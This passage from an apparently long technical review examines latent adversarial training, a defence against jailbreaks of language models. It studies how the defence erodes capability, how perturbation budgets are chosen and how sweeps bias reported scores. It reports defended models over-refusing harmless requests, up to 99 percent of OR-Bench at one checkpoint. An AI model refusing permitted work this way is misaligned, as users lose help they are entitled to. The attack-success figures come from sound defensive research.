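| Rephrased requests | 56.4 | 82.3 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| Rephrased requests and perturbed embeddings | 55.8 | 81.4 | 54.3 | 15.0 |

The MT-Bench scores of the four defended models are within a point of one another, although their adversaries and levels of protection differ greatly. The model trained on rephrased requests was trained without perturbations. It also answered 94 percent of the prompts in a test of over-refusal, so refusals can't explain much of its seven-point drop. Training it to imitate UltraChat is a more likely cause. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on UltraChat and then improved it with preference training, and more training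 on UltraChat may have partly undone that improvement. A LAT version with the KL loss scored 62.1 on MT-Bench, slightly above the original, but it was much less well protected.

The drop was larger for Qwen2.5-14B, a more capable model, whose MT-Bench score fell from 85.3 to 71.8 after training on rephrased requests. This fits Sheshadri and colleagues' explanation, since a better chatbot loses more by imitating weaker answers. Their own Llama-2 results are less clear. Refusal training with the supervised loss left Llama-2's MT-Bench score almost unchanged on average, but the three runs varied widely.

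### One collapse and its training settings

The LAT model in the table kept only about 12 percent of its above-chance accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of exam questions. It scored 31.7, and guessing would score about 25.

The supervised loss may not have caused the collapse. The LAT version with the KL loss did score 55.4 on MMLU, close to the original, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5 percent of harmful requests to that version, compared with 52.5 percent for the collapsed one. Safety training had evidently changed the KL version much less, and that alone might explain why it kept its MMLU score.

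The other rows of the table also count against this explanation. Three models trained with a supervised benign loss on UltraChat kept their exam scores. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same form of loss while perturbing the hidden layers of Llama-2, which lost only one point on MMLU. Supervised training on benign text therefore isn't enough to cause a collapse, even when combined with LAT.

*MIXAT* trained its LAT models for 100 steps with the official code, while the other defences ran for 300 or 760 steps. It doesn't report LAT's perturbation budget, learning rate or weight on the benign loss. It reports that LAT was difficult to tune on Zephyr, because settings that made the model more robust also noticeably reduced its ARC scores and how often it answered harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found LAT sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size, and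 had to deal with numerical errors to keep training stable.

The most likely explanation is a poorly tuned run in which the defence loss outweighed the benign loss. The KL form might have prevented that, but these results don't show that it would have. To find out, researchers would need to train both versions with the same budget and learning rate, repeat each run several times, and compare versions with similar protection.

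The collapsed model still scored as well on MT-Bench as the models whose exam scores had not collapsed. MT-Bench prompts resemble the text the benign loss covers, whereas the exam questions came without a chat template. The benign loss may have preserved the model's conversational ability but not its other abilities. Its conversation was still impaired, since it complied with only 45 percent of 40 simple harmless requests.

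### Arithmetic, code and other languages

Both forms of the benign loss measure the model's behaviour only on the text the developer supplies. A weight change that doesn't alter the model's predictions on that text doesn't increase the loss, however much it changes the model's behaviour on other text.

Consider a toy model whose activations have two dimensions and whose confidence in the right answer is a weighted sum of the two. The weights start at $(2, 1)$. A chat prompt produces the activation $(1, 0)$ and an arithmetic question produces $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the model's confidence is 2 on both. Suppose safety training changes the weights to $(2, -1)$:

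$$\text{chat:}\quad 2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{arithmetic:}\quad 2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

The chat answer is as good as before, so a benign loss on chat text does not change, but the arithmetic answer is much worse. The damage would have been smaller if the arithmetic activation had been closer to $(1, 0)$. Training on benign chat text protects another task only to the extent that the model uses the same internal features for both.

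How much the features used in chat overlap with those used in other tasks is an empirical question. Answering a history question and chatting about history probably have a lot in common. Writing a working program may depend on features that rarely matter in conversation, such as those that track brackets and variable names. Training on UltraChat might do little to protect replies in Swahili, because its conversations are in English. Llama-3's results after LAT are compatible with protection limited to tasks that resemble chat. The model answered harmless requests about as readily as before and kept nearly all of its MT-Bench score, but lost 2.5 points on MMLU.

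Sheshadri and colleagues used other harmless text in some experiments. For backdoors, they trained on pairs of more and less helpful replies. For hazardous knowledge, they used Wikipedia articles and, in the gradient ascent experiments, a collection of instructions and answers. None of these collections focuses on code or on languages other than English. The team also didn't vary the harmless text while keeping everything else fixed, the most direct way to measure how far its protection extends. A developer who needs a model to do arithmetic and programming could add some examples of each to UltraChat as an easy precaution.

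### Perturbing the harmless prompts too

Neither of Sheshadri and colleagues' benign losses includes the adversary, so the model encounters perturbed activations only on harmful requests. It could learn to refuse whenever its activations look perturbed, without getting any better at recognising harm.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* closes off this shortcut by perturbing the harmless prompts as well. Its benign loss is

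$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, v_k)\,\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, and $v_k$ is one of the adversary's perturbations. The new model has to predict each token as the undisturbed original would, even while the perturbation is in place. The reply $y$ also comes from the original model instead of UltraChat, so the comparison follows text that the chatbot would actually write. As written, the formula has no separate term for undisturbed prompts, which are the ones that users send.

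The team trained three chatbots and tested them on AlpacaEval, which compares replies to open-ended instructions, and on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful. They also reported a single average score across ARC-Challenge (harder science questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| | Average of the three ability tests | AlpacaEval win rate (original model = 50) | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused (%) |
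|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 → 76.8 | 48.5 | 5.6 → 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.9 → 63.1 | 47.6 | 10.0 → 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.1 → 57.3 | 48.5 | 1.2 → 4.2 |

The models kept most of their measured ability, and their average scores were 0.5 to 1.7 points higher than those of targeted LAT models the team trained for comparison. They also refused roughly two to three and a half times as many harmless requests as before. The averages may hide a larger loss on one test. If the whole 2.6-point drop in Qwen's average came from GSM8K, its score on that arithmetic test would have fallen by almost eight points.

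It isn't clear how much the new benign loss contributed to these results. The method also used a different adversary, and its harmless training data included 1,000 OR-Bench requests and 1,000 UltraChat prompts. The training and test requests did not overlap, but training on the same kind of request probably reduced over-refusal. The team did not train a version without the benign loss, or one with undisturbed harmless prompts.

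When the perturbations on Qwen exceeded a certain strength, over-refusal rose and the AlpacaEval win rate fell, even with the benign loss in place. The size of the perturbations therefore still matters when the harmless prompts are perturbed.

The team also did not test whether the models could still write a harmless program or answer a harmless question in Spanish. This gap matters more for this method than for ordinary LAT, because some of the perturbations drew out harmful answers in code or in other languages, and training taught the models to refuse in those situations. After training, the team did check that the models resisted harmful requests hidden in code or translated into other languages.

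## How perturbation budgets were chosen and what that choice protects

The perturbation budget ε affects both how well LAT protects a model and how much ability the model loses. A team that tries several budgets and keeps the one with the best scores will report smaller losses than a team that uses the same method but picks a budget without testing alternatives. The way a team chose its budget therefore affects how strongly steady MMLU and MT-Bench scores support a claim that LAT preserves ability.

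### What the two teams documented

In the preprint of the targeted paper, Sheshadri and colleagues explain in one sentence that they chose the perturbation budget by running hyperparameter sweeps in every experiment. A sweep trains a model with each of several settings and compares the results. The preprint doesn't give the budgets they tried, the ones they kept or how they chose among them. It is more precise about other settings, such as the perturbed layers, the 1,024 training steps for removing backdoors and the two constants in RMU.

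The README for Sheshadri and colleagues' code gives no budgets either, but refers readers to notebooks covering the experiments. The page listing the team's released checkpoints doesn't mention them. A notebook can show which budget a team used, but not why, unless someone wrote the reason down.

Later papers offer a clue to the value. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) apply LAT to statements about personality instead of harmful requests, with a budget of 6, 16 PGD iterations and four weight updates per perturbation. Assogba and colleagues used the same three settings when they re-trained LAT models as a baseline. The two teams are unlikely to have chosen all three independently, so 6 may well be a default in the released code.

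The preprint does explain one decision about the budget. When the team combined LAT with RMU, they tried placing the adversary two layers before the layer where RMU redirects the activations. This position needed a smaller budget, because with a larger one the adversary kept the model from unlearning at all. The explanation does not mention general ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues may also have chosen the other budgets mainly for protection. They probably considered ordinary performance too, since they say they aimed for a better trade-off between the two. But the claim that they tuned the budgets to keep the capability scores flat is an inference, and a strict version of it fits their results poorly, because Llama-3 lost 2.5 points on MMLU and LAT lowered the score in all ten backdoor comparisons.

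Casper and colleagues plotted results for many perturbation budgets, so they had less need for a rule for choosing one. They list the choice of budget among the method's limitations, writing that the size of a perturbation is difficult to interpret or to select in a principled way.

### Too small and too large

With a tiny budget, the adversary can't make the model comply with a harmful request, and LAT does little more than plain refusal training while using several times as much compute.

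A large budget causes a different problem, because the model may learn to refuse harmless requests. Suppose one direction in the activations tracks how dangerous a request seems, with a request for a nerve agent recipe at 10 and a harmless question about mixing cleaning products at 5. With a budget of 2, the adversary can move the harmful request anywhere between 8 and 12, and training teaches the model to refuse throughout that range. With a budget of 6, the range runs from 4 to 16 and includes the harmless question. The model may still be able to tell the two requests apart by other features, but this becomes harder the more freely the adversary can change those features too. Real prompts may also never reach 16, so training the model to refuse there could change its weights for no benefit.

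Simply shrinking the budget has a drawback, according to the University of Oxford project description. Current methods search only near known harmful prompts, partly to avoid unreachable activations, and so miss activations that a new kind of attack might produce. A single radius can therefore be too large in some directions and too small in others.

In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues connect this trade-off to the data manifold, roughly the region where real examples lie. They argue that adversarial examples outside the manifold make a model more robust, while those on it improve generalization to new data. If this applies to LAT, a larger budget would tend to shift training from improving generalization toward improving robustness.

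Merzouk and colleagues found that the attack success rate kept falling as the perturbation budget grew, but clearly more slowly beyond a budget of 1. They conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the exact value and that 6 is a safe choice. That is reasonable for protection, but they report no capability scores by budget. If capability continues to fall after protection has levelled off, a budget of 6 reduces capability more than a budget of 1 and adds little protection. In the target-free variant of LAT, stronger perturbations did increase over-refusal past a certain point, so a developer should check how both protection and capability change with the budget. Protection may also level off at a different budget in ordinary LAT, which trains on harmful requests.

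### Why one norm means different things at different layers

Activations usually grow as they pass through the model, because each layer adds to the residual stream. If the vector for a token has a norm of 12 at an early layer and 120 at a late one, a fixed budget of 6 allows a 50 percent change at the early layer and a 5 percent change at the late one. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of layers by using a proportional budget.

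The layers after the perturbation matter too, since they can amplify it or dampen it. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, show that when an adversary perturbs several layers, the combined change near the output is approximately

$$\sum_{k} J_k\,\delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the perturbation at layer $k$. The Jacobian $J_k$ is a table of how strongly each late activation responds to a small change in each activation at layer $k$. Suppose, with just one number per layer, that the Jacobian is 3 at layer 8 and 0.5 at layer 30. A perturbation of 2 at each layer then contributes 6 from layer 8 and only 1 from layer 30, for a total of 7. Adding a perturbed layer therefore strengthens the adversary even if no single budget changes. The approximation becomes less reliable as the perturbations grow.

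Merzouk and colleagues restricted the adversary to one layer at a time. Perturbing layers 8 to 16 of Alibaba's chatbot Qwen3-8B reduced attacks most, while perturbing the embeddings or the final layers was much less effective. They suggest this is because the middle layers represent the relevant concepts most abstractly. Part of the difference could also arise because using the same norm at every layer doesn't correct for the size of the activations or the effect of later layers.

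The number of tokens also matters. A budget can apply to the whole grid of perturbations or to each token's row separately. With 25 tokens, a budget of 6 per token allows the whole grid to reach a norm of $6 \times \sqrt{25} = 30$. Two papers that both report a budget of 6 could therefore describe adversaries of very different strength. This is one reason to distrust a budget borrowed from another model or codebase until someone has tested it on the new one.

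### Luck in a sweep

No formula gives the right budget, so developers have to try several, and choosing the best result introduces bias even when everyone is honest. Suppose a team tries 20 settings, each of which truly lowers the MMLU score by 2 points. The measured drops will differ because training runs vary by chance. Sheshadri and colleagues report a standard error of 0.9 points for Llama-3 after RT-EAT-LAT, averaged over three runs, and we can use that as the size of this variation.

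If the variation follows a normal distribution, the luckiest of 20 results will be about 1.87 standard errors better than average. The apparent loss of the best setting is then

$$2.0 - 1.87 \times 0.9 \approx 0.3 \text{ points}$$

The team would report almost no loss, although the setting they chose is no better than the other 19. The bias is larger if they train each setting only once, because single runs vary by about 1.6 points.

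| Settings tried | Apparent loss of the best, three runs each | Apparent loss of the best, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

A negative number means the training appears to have improved the model. These figures are a worst case because they assume the team chooses by MMLU score alone. A team that also considers attack success will often reject the setting with the luckiest MMLU score.

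The team can correct this bias simply by retraining at the chosen setting with new random seeds and reporting only the new scores, which on average show the true loss of 2 points. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged their jailbreak results over three seeds, which removes the bias if the sweep used different seeds. They don't say in the preprint whether it did.

### Damage that the chosen score omits

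New seeds can't correct for a skill that the team never measured. Consider three settings with invented results, free of any random variation.

| Setting | Successful attacks (%) | MMLU loss (points) | Arithmetic loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 0.9 | 20 |
| R | 3 | 1.4 | 5 |

Suppose the team wants the fewest successful attacks with at most one point lost on MMLU. They choose Q over R because R's MMLU loss is slightly over the limit, even though R gives the same protection and preserves far more arithmetic ability. If they retrain Q with new seeds, they will get the same 0.9-point loss on MMLU and unreported 20-point loss in arithmetic.

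The MMLU figure for Q is correct, but it isn't representative of the model's general performance, because the team chose Q partly for its good MMLU score. Among settings with similar protection, choosing this way favours those that damage abilities MMLU doesn't test.

### An explicit limit on MMLU

A variant of LAT shows how far a chosen score and an omitted one can diverge. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the method that Merzouk and colleagues use. The earlier version trains chatbots on 66 short statements about personality and uses no harmful requests. The model learns to agree with desirable statements, such as "I choose words with care", and disagree with undesirable ones, while the adversary perturbs its activations to produce the opposite answer.

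Le and colleagues report that they trained models with many combinations of settings and chose the one with the lowest attack success rate among those that lost at most 2 percent on MMLU. For a second version, LPA-overfit, they allowed a loss of up to 15 percent. They also excluded models that produced looping text on two or more of 100 test questions.

The table shows the results for both versions. The attack figure is an average over six kinds of attack, and the last column is a score on harmless prompts. All figures are out of 100 except MT-Bench, which is scored from 0 to 1.

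| | Attack success | MMLU | MT-Bench | GSM8K (arithmetic) | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 20.8 | 63.0 | 0.794 | 75.4 | 99 |
| LPA | 2.3 | 61.4 | 0.734 | 73.7 | 99 |
| LPA-overfit | 1.2 | 60.7 | 0.467 | 66.0 | 88 |
| **Llama-2-7B-chat** | 17.2 | 46.4 | 0.632 | 24.4 | 78 |
| LPA | 14.3 | 46.4 | 0.618 | 24.3 | 79 |
| LPA-overfit | 7.5 | 46.3 | 0.606 | 23.7 | 60 |

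On Llama-3, LPA-overfit lost 2.3 points on MMLU, about 6 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy, while its MT-Bench score fell by 41 percent. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have thought the two versions nearly equivalent, even though one had become a poor chatbot. The 15 percent limit on MMLU loss did not prevent this, because the model's writing deteriorated long before its MMLU score fell that far.

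Even the stricter 2 percent limit would have excluded LPA-overfit only narrowly. The two versions of Llama-3, LPA and LPA-overfit, are 0.7 points apart on MMLU, less than the standard error that Sheshadri and colleagues found over three runs of LAT on the same chatbot. With slightly better luck, LPA-overfit could have passed. The only listed setting that differs between the two versions is the number of training steps, which is 11 for LPA and 18 for LPA-overfit. Seven extra steps were enough to ruin the MT-Bench score, so the perturbation budget is only one of several settings that a developer can tune in this way.

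The Llama-2 results show another weakness of the rule. LPA-overfit lost only 0.1 points on MMLU, well within the stricter limit, and fewer attacks of every kind succeeded against it. By the stated rule, Le and colleagues should have chosen it over the model they call LPA. They must have considered something else, plausibly the score on harmless prompts, which fell from 78 to 60 in LPA-overfit. If so, they were right to depart from the rule.

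These models aren't typical of LAT. Training a chatbot on one-sentence replies could easily damage its writing before its knowledge, which would make the gap between MMLU and MT-Bench unusually wide. Still, the example shows that a team can set a limit on MMLU loss, stay within it and end up with a badly damaged model.

### Stopping when the scores begin to fall

Merzouk and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Le's, used a broader rule in July 2026. They compared methods at the most robust point where utility, measured by MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, was "statistically unaffected". Their own method reached this point on Qwen3-8B after 30 steps. They also trained a model with ordinary LAT on harmful requests and stopped when its utility began to fall. They acknowledge that this made the LAT model more vulnerable to attack than the models in the targeted paper.

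A rule like this nearly guarantees steady scores on the tests it uses, because training stops sooner if a method damages the model quickly. Steady scores are therefore little evidence of how harmful a method is, and the useful comparison is how much protection each method achieved before the scores fell. Merzouk and colleagues also do the reverse for variants of their own method, comparing scores on a short version of MMLU at the point where each variant lets through at most 5 percent of direct harmful requests. That comparison can reveal a loss of ability because the models were not selected for having little of it.

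A capability score described as "statistically unaffected" may still have fallen. Suppose single runs vary by 1.6 points, as on Llama-3. Over eight runs, the number Merzouk and colleagues used, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and a loss of less than roughly 1.1 points would usually go undetected. With three runs, that threshold would rise to about 1.8 points. A team that did fewer runs could therefore train for longer before noticing any damage, and report more protection with no apparent loss of capability.

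The broader rule still missed a large increase in refusals of harmless requests. At the checkpoint where Merzouk and colleagues stopped LAT, the model refused 99 percent of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in OR-Bench, compared with 53 percent for the original Qwen3-8B. They point out that MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA can't detect such a change because their questions don't involve sensitive topics.

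Their experiment on Mistral-7B is a small test of how well the chosen settings carry over. They reused the budget and layers from Qwen3-8B but trained for eight steps instead of 30, and measured five abilities.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 0.15 | 0.21 |
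| Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Four scores stayed the same or improved, but Lambada fell by nine points. The tests that Merzouk and colleagues had used to decide when to stop on Qwen3-8B included MMLU, which didn't change, but not Lambada. Lambada requires a model to use the context of a whole passage, so a user who wanted help with long documents might notice the loss.

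### The case for a tuned budget

Tuning is still the right thing to do. A developer releasing a model will try several budgets and keep one that combines good protection with small losses. Scores from a randomly chosen budget would describe a model that nobody would deploy. If a method can produce a safe and useful model after a day of tuning, it is more valuable than its average over all settings would suggest. The remaining question is how much computing time and effort the search takes, since both LAT teams found the method difficult to configure.

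Small losses on the measured tests also provide some evidence about the others. Large weight changes probably harm many skills at once, so a setting that spares MMLU may spare arithmetic too. In a simple model, the loss on each test is the sum of damage $d$ that all skills share and damage specific to that test:

$$\text{MMLU loss} = d + u \qquad\qquad \text{arithmetic loss} = d + v$$

Suppose that $d$, $u$ and $v$ vary independently between settings. If a team chooses a setting whose MMLU loss is one point below average, the expected arithmetic loss falls by

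$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\mathrm{Var}(d) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

points. When shared and specific damage vary equally, this is half a point. When nearly all the variation is specific to MMLU, it is close to zero.

The results of Le and colleagues suggest that some damage affects several capabilities at once. On Llama-3, the version with the smaller MMLU loss also did better at arithmetic, conversation and harmless prompts. The gap was only 0.7 points on MMLU but 7.7 on GSM8K. On Llama-2, the MMLU score hardly moved while the score on harmless prompts fell by 18 points. MMLU scores can therefore show which of two models is more damaged but give little idea of how much.

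Steady scores on several tests are better evidence of retained capabilities than a steady score on one, if the tests differ enough. Three multiple-choice exams may all miss the same losses. A model that had lost capabilities would be less likely to show steady results across a chat test, an arithmetic test and a count of needless refusals.

A team can also avoid most of the problem by keeping some tests out of the choice of budget. Machine learning researchers routinely tune a model on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another. A team could do the same with whole skills by choosing the budget using MMLU and a few attacks, then reporting arithmetic and programming scores that it didn't use to make the choice. Publishing the scores of every model in the sweep would also help, and would take little extra work because the team has already trained the models.

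The targeted paper does not document how Sheshadri and colleagues chose the perturbation budget, so its 2.5-point MMLU loss can be read in two ways. If they chose the budget by attack success alone, the loss is a fair indication of what LAT does to a skill the budget was not chosen to protect. If MMLU influenced the choice, losses on other skills could easily be larger. Other researchers' later tests of the released checkpoints can help decide between these readings, as long as they cover tasks that played no part in the original sweep.

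## Independent tests on science questions and arithmetic

The clearest signs of damage have since come from two tasks that neither LAT team reported. ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) is a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, nearly all with four options. It is split into ARC-Easy, with about 2,400 test questions, and ARC-Challenge, with about 1,200 harder ones that simple word-matching programs get wrong. GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) has about 1,300 test problems, all arithmetic word problems, such as how many rolls a baker has left after filling six trays of 12 and selling 50. The model writes out its working and a final number, so guessing would score close to zero.

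### The familiar scores in other hands

Several teams have also repeated the targeted paper's tests on LAT versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, compared the released checkpoint with their own defence, which trains a model to refuse even after they remove the direction in its activations that marks a request as harmful. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, perturbed only the activation dimensions most consistently linked to refusal and used targeted LAT as a baseline. The table shows their results alongside those of the targeted paper and two teams discussed earlier.

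| Tested by | Llama-3 model with LAT | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted paper | Average of three runs | 63.8 → 61.3 | 0.839 → 0.829 |
| Yu and colleagues | Released checkpoint | 65.9 → 63.8 | 0.724 → 0.654 |
| *MIXAT* | Released checkpoint | 60.8 → 58.3 | 0.733 → 0.673 |
| Le and colleagues | Not specified | 63.0 → 61.3 | 0.794 → 0.763 |
| Yi and colleagues | Not specified | 62.6 → 62.2 | – |

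The MMLU result is well supported. None of these four tests found a larger loss than the targeted paper did, although a version of Llama-3 that the *MIXAT* team re-trained lost 4.9 points. The MT-Bench result has less support. All three independent tests found a larger drop than the original 0.010, and the two that definitely used the released checkpoint found drops of 0.06 and 0.07. Yu and colleagues compared five defences on Llama-3, and LAT had the lowest MMLU and MT-Bench scores.

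Le and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues for the claim that LAT can severely degrade utility, but Yu and colleagues call the effect of adversarial training on general capability "overall negligible". Both descriptions can mislead readers, because a 10 percent fall in MT-Bench score is more than negligible but well short of severe.

### School science

Besides the Zephyr model that collapsed after training with a supervised benign loss, *MIXAT* reports ARC scores for four LAT models that use the KL form. One is the released Llama-3 checkpoint, and the *MIXAT* team trained the other three with the official code. MT-Bench scores are out of 100 here, and all other scores are percentages.

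| | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, released checkpoint | 79.1 → 73.1 | 49.1 → 42.7 | 60.8 → 58.3 | 73.3 → 67.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, re-trained | 79.1 → 57.9 | 49.1 → 33.5 | 60.8 → 55.9 | 73.3 → 72.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, re-trained | 81.0 → 50.3 | 55.2 → 34.5 | 56.2 → 55.4 | 61.4 → 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, re-trained | 83.8 → 81.8 | 57.8 → 54.4 | 77.7 → 72.7 | 85.3 → 82.6 |

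Zephyr is the most striking case. On the two benchmarks that the LAT authors favoured, it looks untouched: it lost less than a point on MMLU and gained slightly on MT-Bench. On ARC-Easy it lost over 30 points. With 25 percent as the score for guessing, the shares of above-chance accuracy that it lost are

$$\text{MMLU:}\quad \frac{56.2 - 55.4}{56.2 - 25} \approx 3\% \qquad\qquad \text{ARC-Easy:}\quad \frac{81.0 - 50.3}{81.0 - 25} \approx 55\%$$

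The same calculation for all four models gives these losses, in percent of above-chance accuracy:

| | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, released checkpoint | 11 | 27 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B, re-trained | 39 | 65 | 14 |
| Zephyr-7B, re-trained | 55 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, re-trained | 3 | 10 | 9 |

Every model scored lower on ARC, but Qwen's losses are moderate and in line with its MMLU loss, so the official code doesn't always cause a collapse. Other defences don't have this effect. *MIXAT* applied three rival defences to Llama-3, including one that perturbs the input embeddings, and both ARC scores rose slightly with each.

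The team compressed all these models to four bits, but the effect on scores is too small to matter here. Compression lowered the original Zephyr's score by 0.3 points on ARC-Easy and about two points on ARC-Challenge, and it lowered the scores of two defended versions by at most three points on either test.

### Did Zephyr forget its science?

Probably not, or at least not much of it. About a fifth of MMLU's questions come from science, technology and mathematics, and many of those are harder than anything in ARC-Easy. Suppose Zephyr began at its average level on these subjects and then lost 55 percent of its above-chance accuracy on them. Its overall MMLU score would have fallen by about

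$$0.2 \times 0.55 \times 31.2 \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

The score fell by 0.8. If the model had forgotten school science, it should also have done worse on high-school biology and physics, which would have lowered the score further unless the model improved elsewhere by a similar amount.

Refusals can't explain much either, because the Zephyr model still answered 95 percent of a set of simple harmless requests, and ARC questions are clearly harmless too.

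The scoring method is a more likely explanation. Programs usually score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, but they often score ARC by comparing the probabilities of the full written answers. *MIXAT* doesn't specify which method it used. The original Llama-3 scored 49.1 percent on ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and 60.8 percent on MMLU, which includes questions for doctors and lawyers. The lower ARC score would be hard to explain if the program had compared letters on both tests.

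If the program did compare full answers, a model could get a question wrong without forgetting anything. For example, a question might ask which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and two of the options might be "carbon dioxide", which is two tokens long, and "oxygen", which is one. The log-probabilities below are invented, and the second column assumes that training lowered the log-probability of every token of plain text by 1.5.

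| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| Oxygen | −3.0 | −4.5 |

The model now gets the question wrong because the right answer has more tokens, so its score drops more. The model could still pick correctly if asked to choose between A and B. Real training would not change every token equally, but any general disturbance to how the model predicts plain text would add this kind of error to a test that scores full answers, and might not affect a test that scores only letters.

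The prompt format also makes a large difference. *MIXAT* repeated the ARC tests on Llama-3 with the chat template on, using the released checkpoint. The figures are percentages.

| | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no template | 79.1 | 49.1 |
| LAT, no template | 73.1 | 42.7 |
| Original, with template | 73.4 | 45.1 |
| LAT, with template | 72.3 | 44.2 |

The independent results most favorable to LAT come from tests with the chat template, where it loses 1.1 points on ARC-Easy instead of 6.0, and 0.9 on ARC-Challenge instead of 6.4. Chatbot users always get the template, so for them the released checkpoint is almost as good at school science as the original model.

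However, the gap closes mainly because the original model does worse with the template, and this handicap may hide some damage that would otherwise show. The three rival defences scored between 76.8 and 78.4 on ARC-Easy with the template, well above LAT's 72.3. Those models had been trained to imitate ordinary chat answers, whereas the KL loss kept the LAT model close to the original, including its weakness on exam questions in chat format. Nobody ran the template test on the re-trained Zephyr, the model for which it would have been most informative.

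### Llama-3 and arithmetic

Le and colleagues used LAT as a baseline for their personality-based method and tested it on GSM8K. The LAT version of Llama-3 solved 45.8 percent of the problems, compared with 75.4 percent for the original. It lost almost 30 points, or 39 percent of the original score, compared with 1.7 points on MMLU. With about 1,300 problems, the choice of questions could explain at most two or three points of the GSM8K gap.

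The loss is also out of proportion to the model's other scores. The version with perturbed embeddings had a much lower MT-Bench score than the LAT version (0.686 against 0.763) but still solved 67.7 percent of the arithmetic problems. Even LPA-overfit, which had become a poor chatbot, solved 66 percent.

This could easily have gone unnoticed on MT-Bench, where only ten of the 80 prompts are about mathematics. If the grades for those ten fell by 40 percent, say from 6.0 to 3.6, the overall average would drop by only 0.3 out of ten, about the same as the drop Le and colleagues measured.

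Refusals explain a small part of the loss. The LAT model's score on harmless prompts fell from 99 to 92. If it refused arithmetic problems at the same rate, its GSM8K score would have been

$$75.4 \times \frac{92}{99} \approx 70$$

which accounts for about five of the 30 points.

A real weakening of the skill could explain the rest, and it wouldn't have to be dramatic. GSM8K problems take several steps, and one slip usually ruins the answer. Suppose every problem takes four steps. A model that gets each step right 93 percent of the time solves about 75 percent of the problems, and one that gets each step right 82 percent of the time solves about 45 percent:

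$$0.93^4 \approx 0.75 \qquad\qquad 0.82^4 \approx 0.45$$

So somewhat more careless mistakes would produce the whole drop. They would barely change MMLU scores, because in the usual version of the test the model answers without writing out any working.

The answer format is the other serious possibility. Programs that mark GSM8K look for the final number in a fixed place, such as after a symbol or at the end of the reply. A program that reads the last number would give no mark to a model that correctly works out that the baker has 22 rolls left, then adds that this is nearly 2 dozen. Le and colleagues don't describe their marking rule, so we can't tell how many of the lost points are due to answer format.

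Yi and colleagues' scores on TriviaQA reflect the brevity of a model's replies at least as much as its knowledge. The test consists of trivia questions without multiple-choice options, and they scored replies by F1, which measures how closely the words of a reply match those of the correct answer. If the answer is "Paris", a reply of "Paris" scores 1 and "It is Paris" scores 0.5. Refusal training raised Llama-3's score from 52.4 to 59.9, though it presumably taught the model no trivia, and the original Gemma-7B scored only 5.0.

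Targeted LAT lowered the TriviaQA score by 0.8 points, to 51.6, and untargeted LAT lowered it by 1.3 points. This is mildly reassuring because TriviaQA requires a model to produce a fact, while MMLU tests whether it recognises one. LAT seems to impair recall of single facts less than it impairs multi-step calculation.

### Two very different versions of Llama-2

The most dramatic result in either group's tests is also the hardest to trust. Le and colleagues report that LAT cut Llama-2's GSM8K score from 24.4 to 7.7 percent and its MT-Bench score from 0.632 to 0.189, a level at which a chatbot is close to useless. The targeted paper reports an MT-Bench score of 0.586 for the same chatbot after RT-EAT-LAT, which would make it only slightly worse.

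The test can't explain the gap, because the original Llama-2 scored about the same in both papers on both MT-Bench and MMLU. Le and colleagues average over two turns of conversation, whereas the targeted paper uses one, but on the first turn alone the LAT model still scored only 0.238, compared with 0.687 for the original.

The two papers therefore almost certainly describe different models. The Llama-2 checkpoints that Sheshadri and colleagues released come from the backdoor and Harry Potter experiments, and apparently none come from the jailbreak experiment. Le and colleagues don't say where their LAT models came from, but they list a training time of 45 to 90 minutes for the method, which suggests they trained at least one themselves. Their Llama-2 model is probably a re-trained version. Their Llama-3 model might be the released checkpoint, because its MMLU score of 61.3 percent matches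 the average in the targeted paper, though that could be a coincidence.

What went wrong with this Llama-2? Its scores divide neatly by type of test.

| | Original Llama-2 | LAT version |
|---|---|---|
| *The model writes nothing* | | |
| MMLU (%) | 46.4 | 43.8 |
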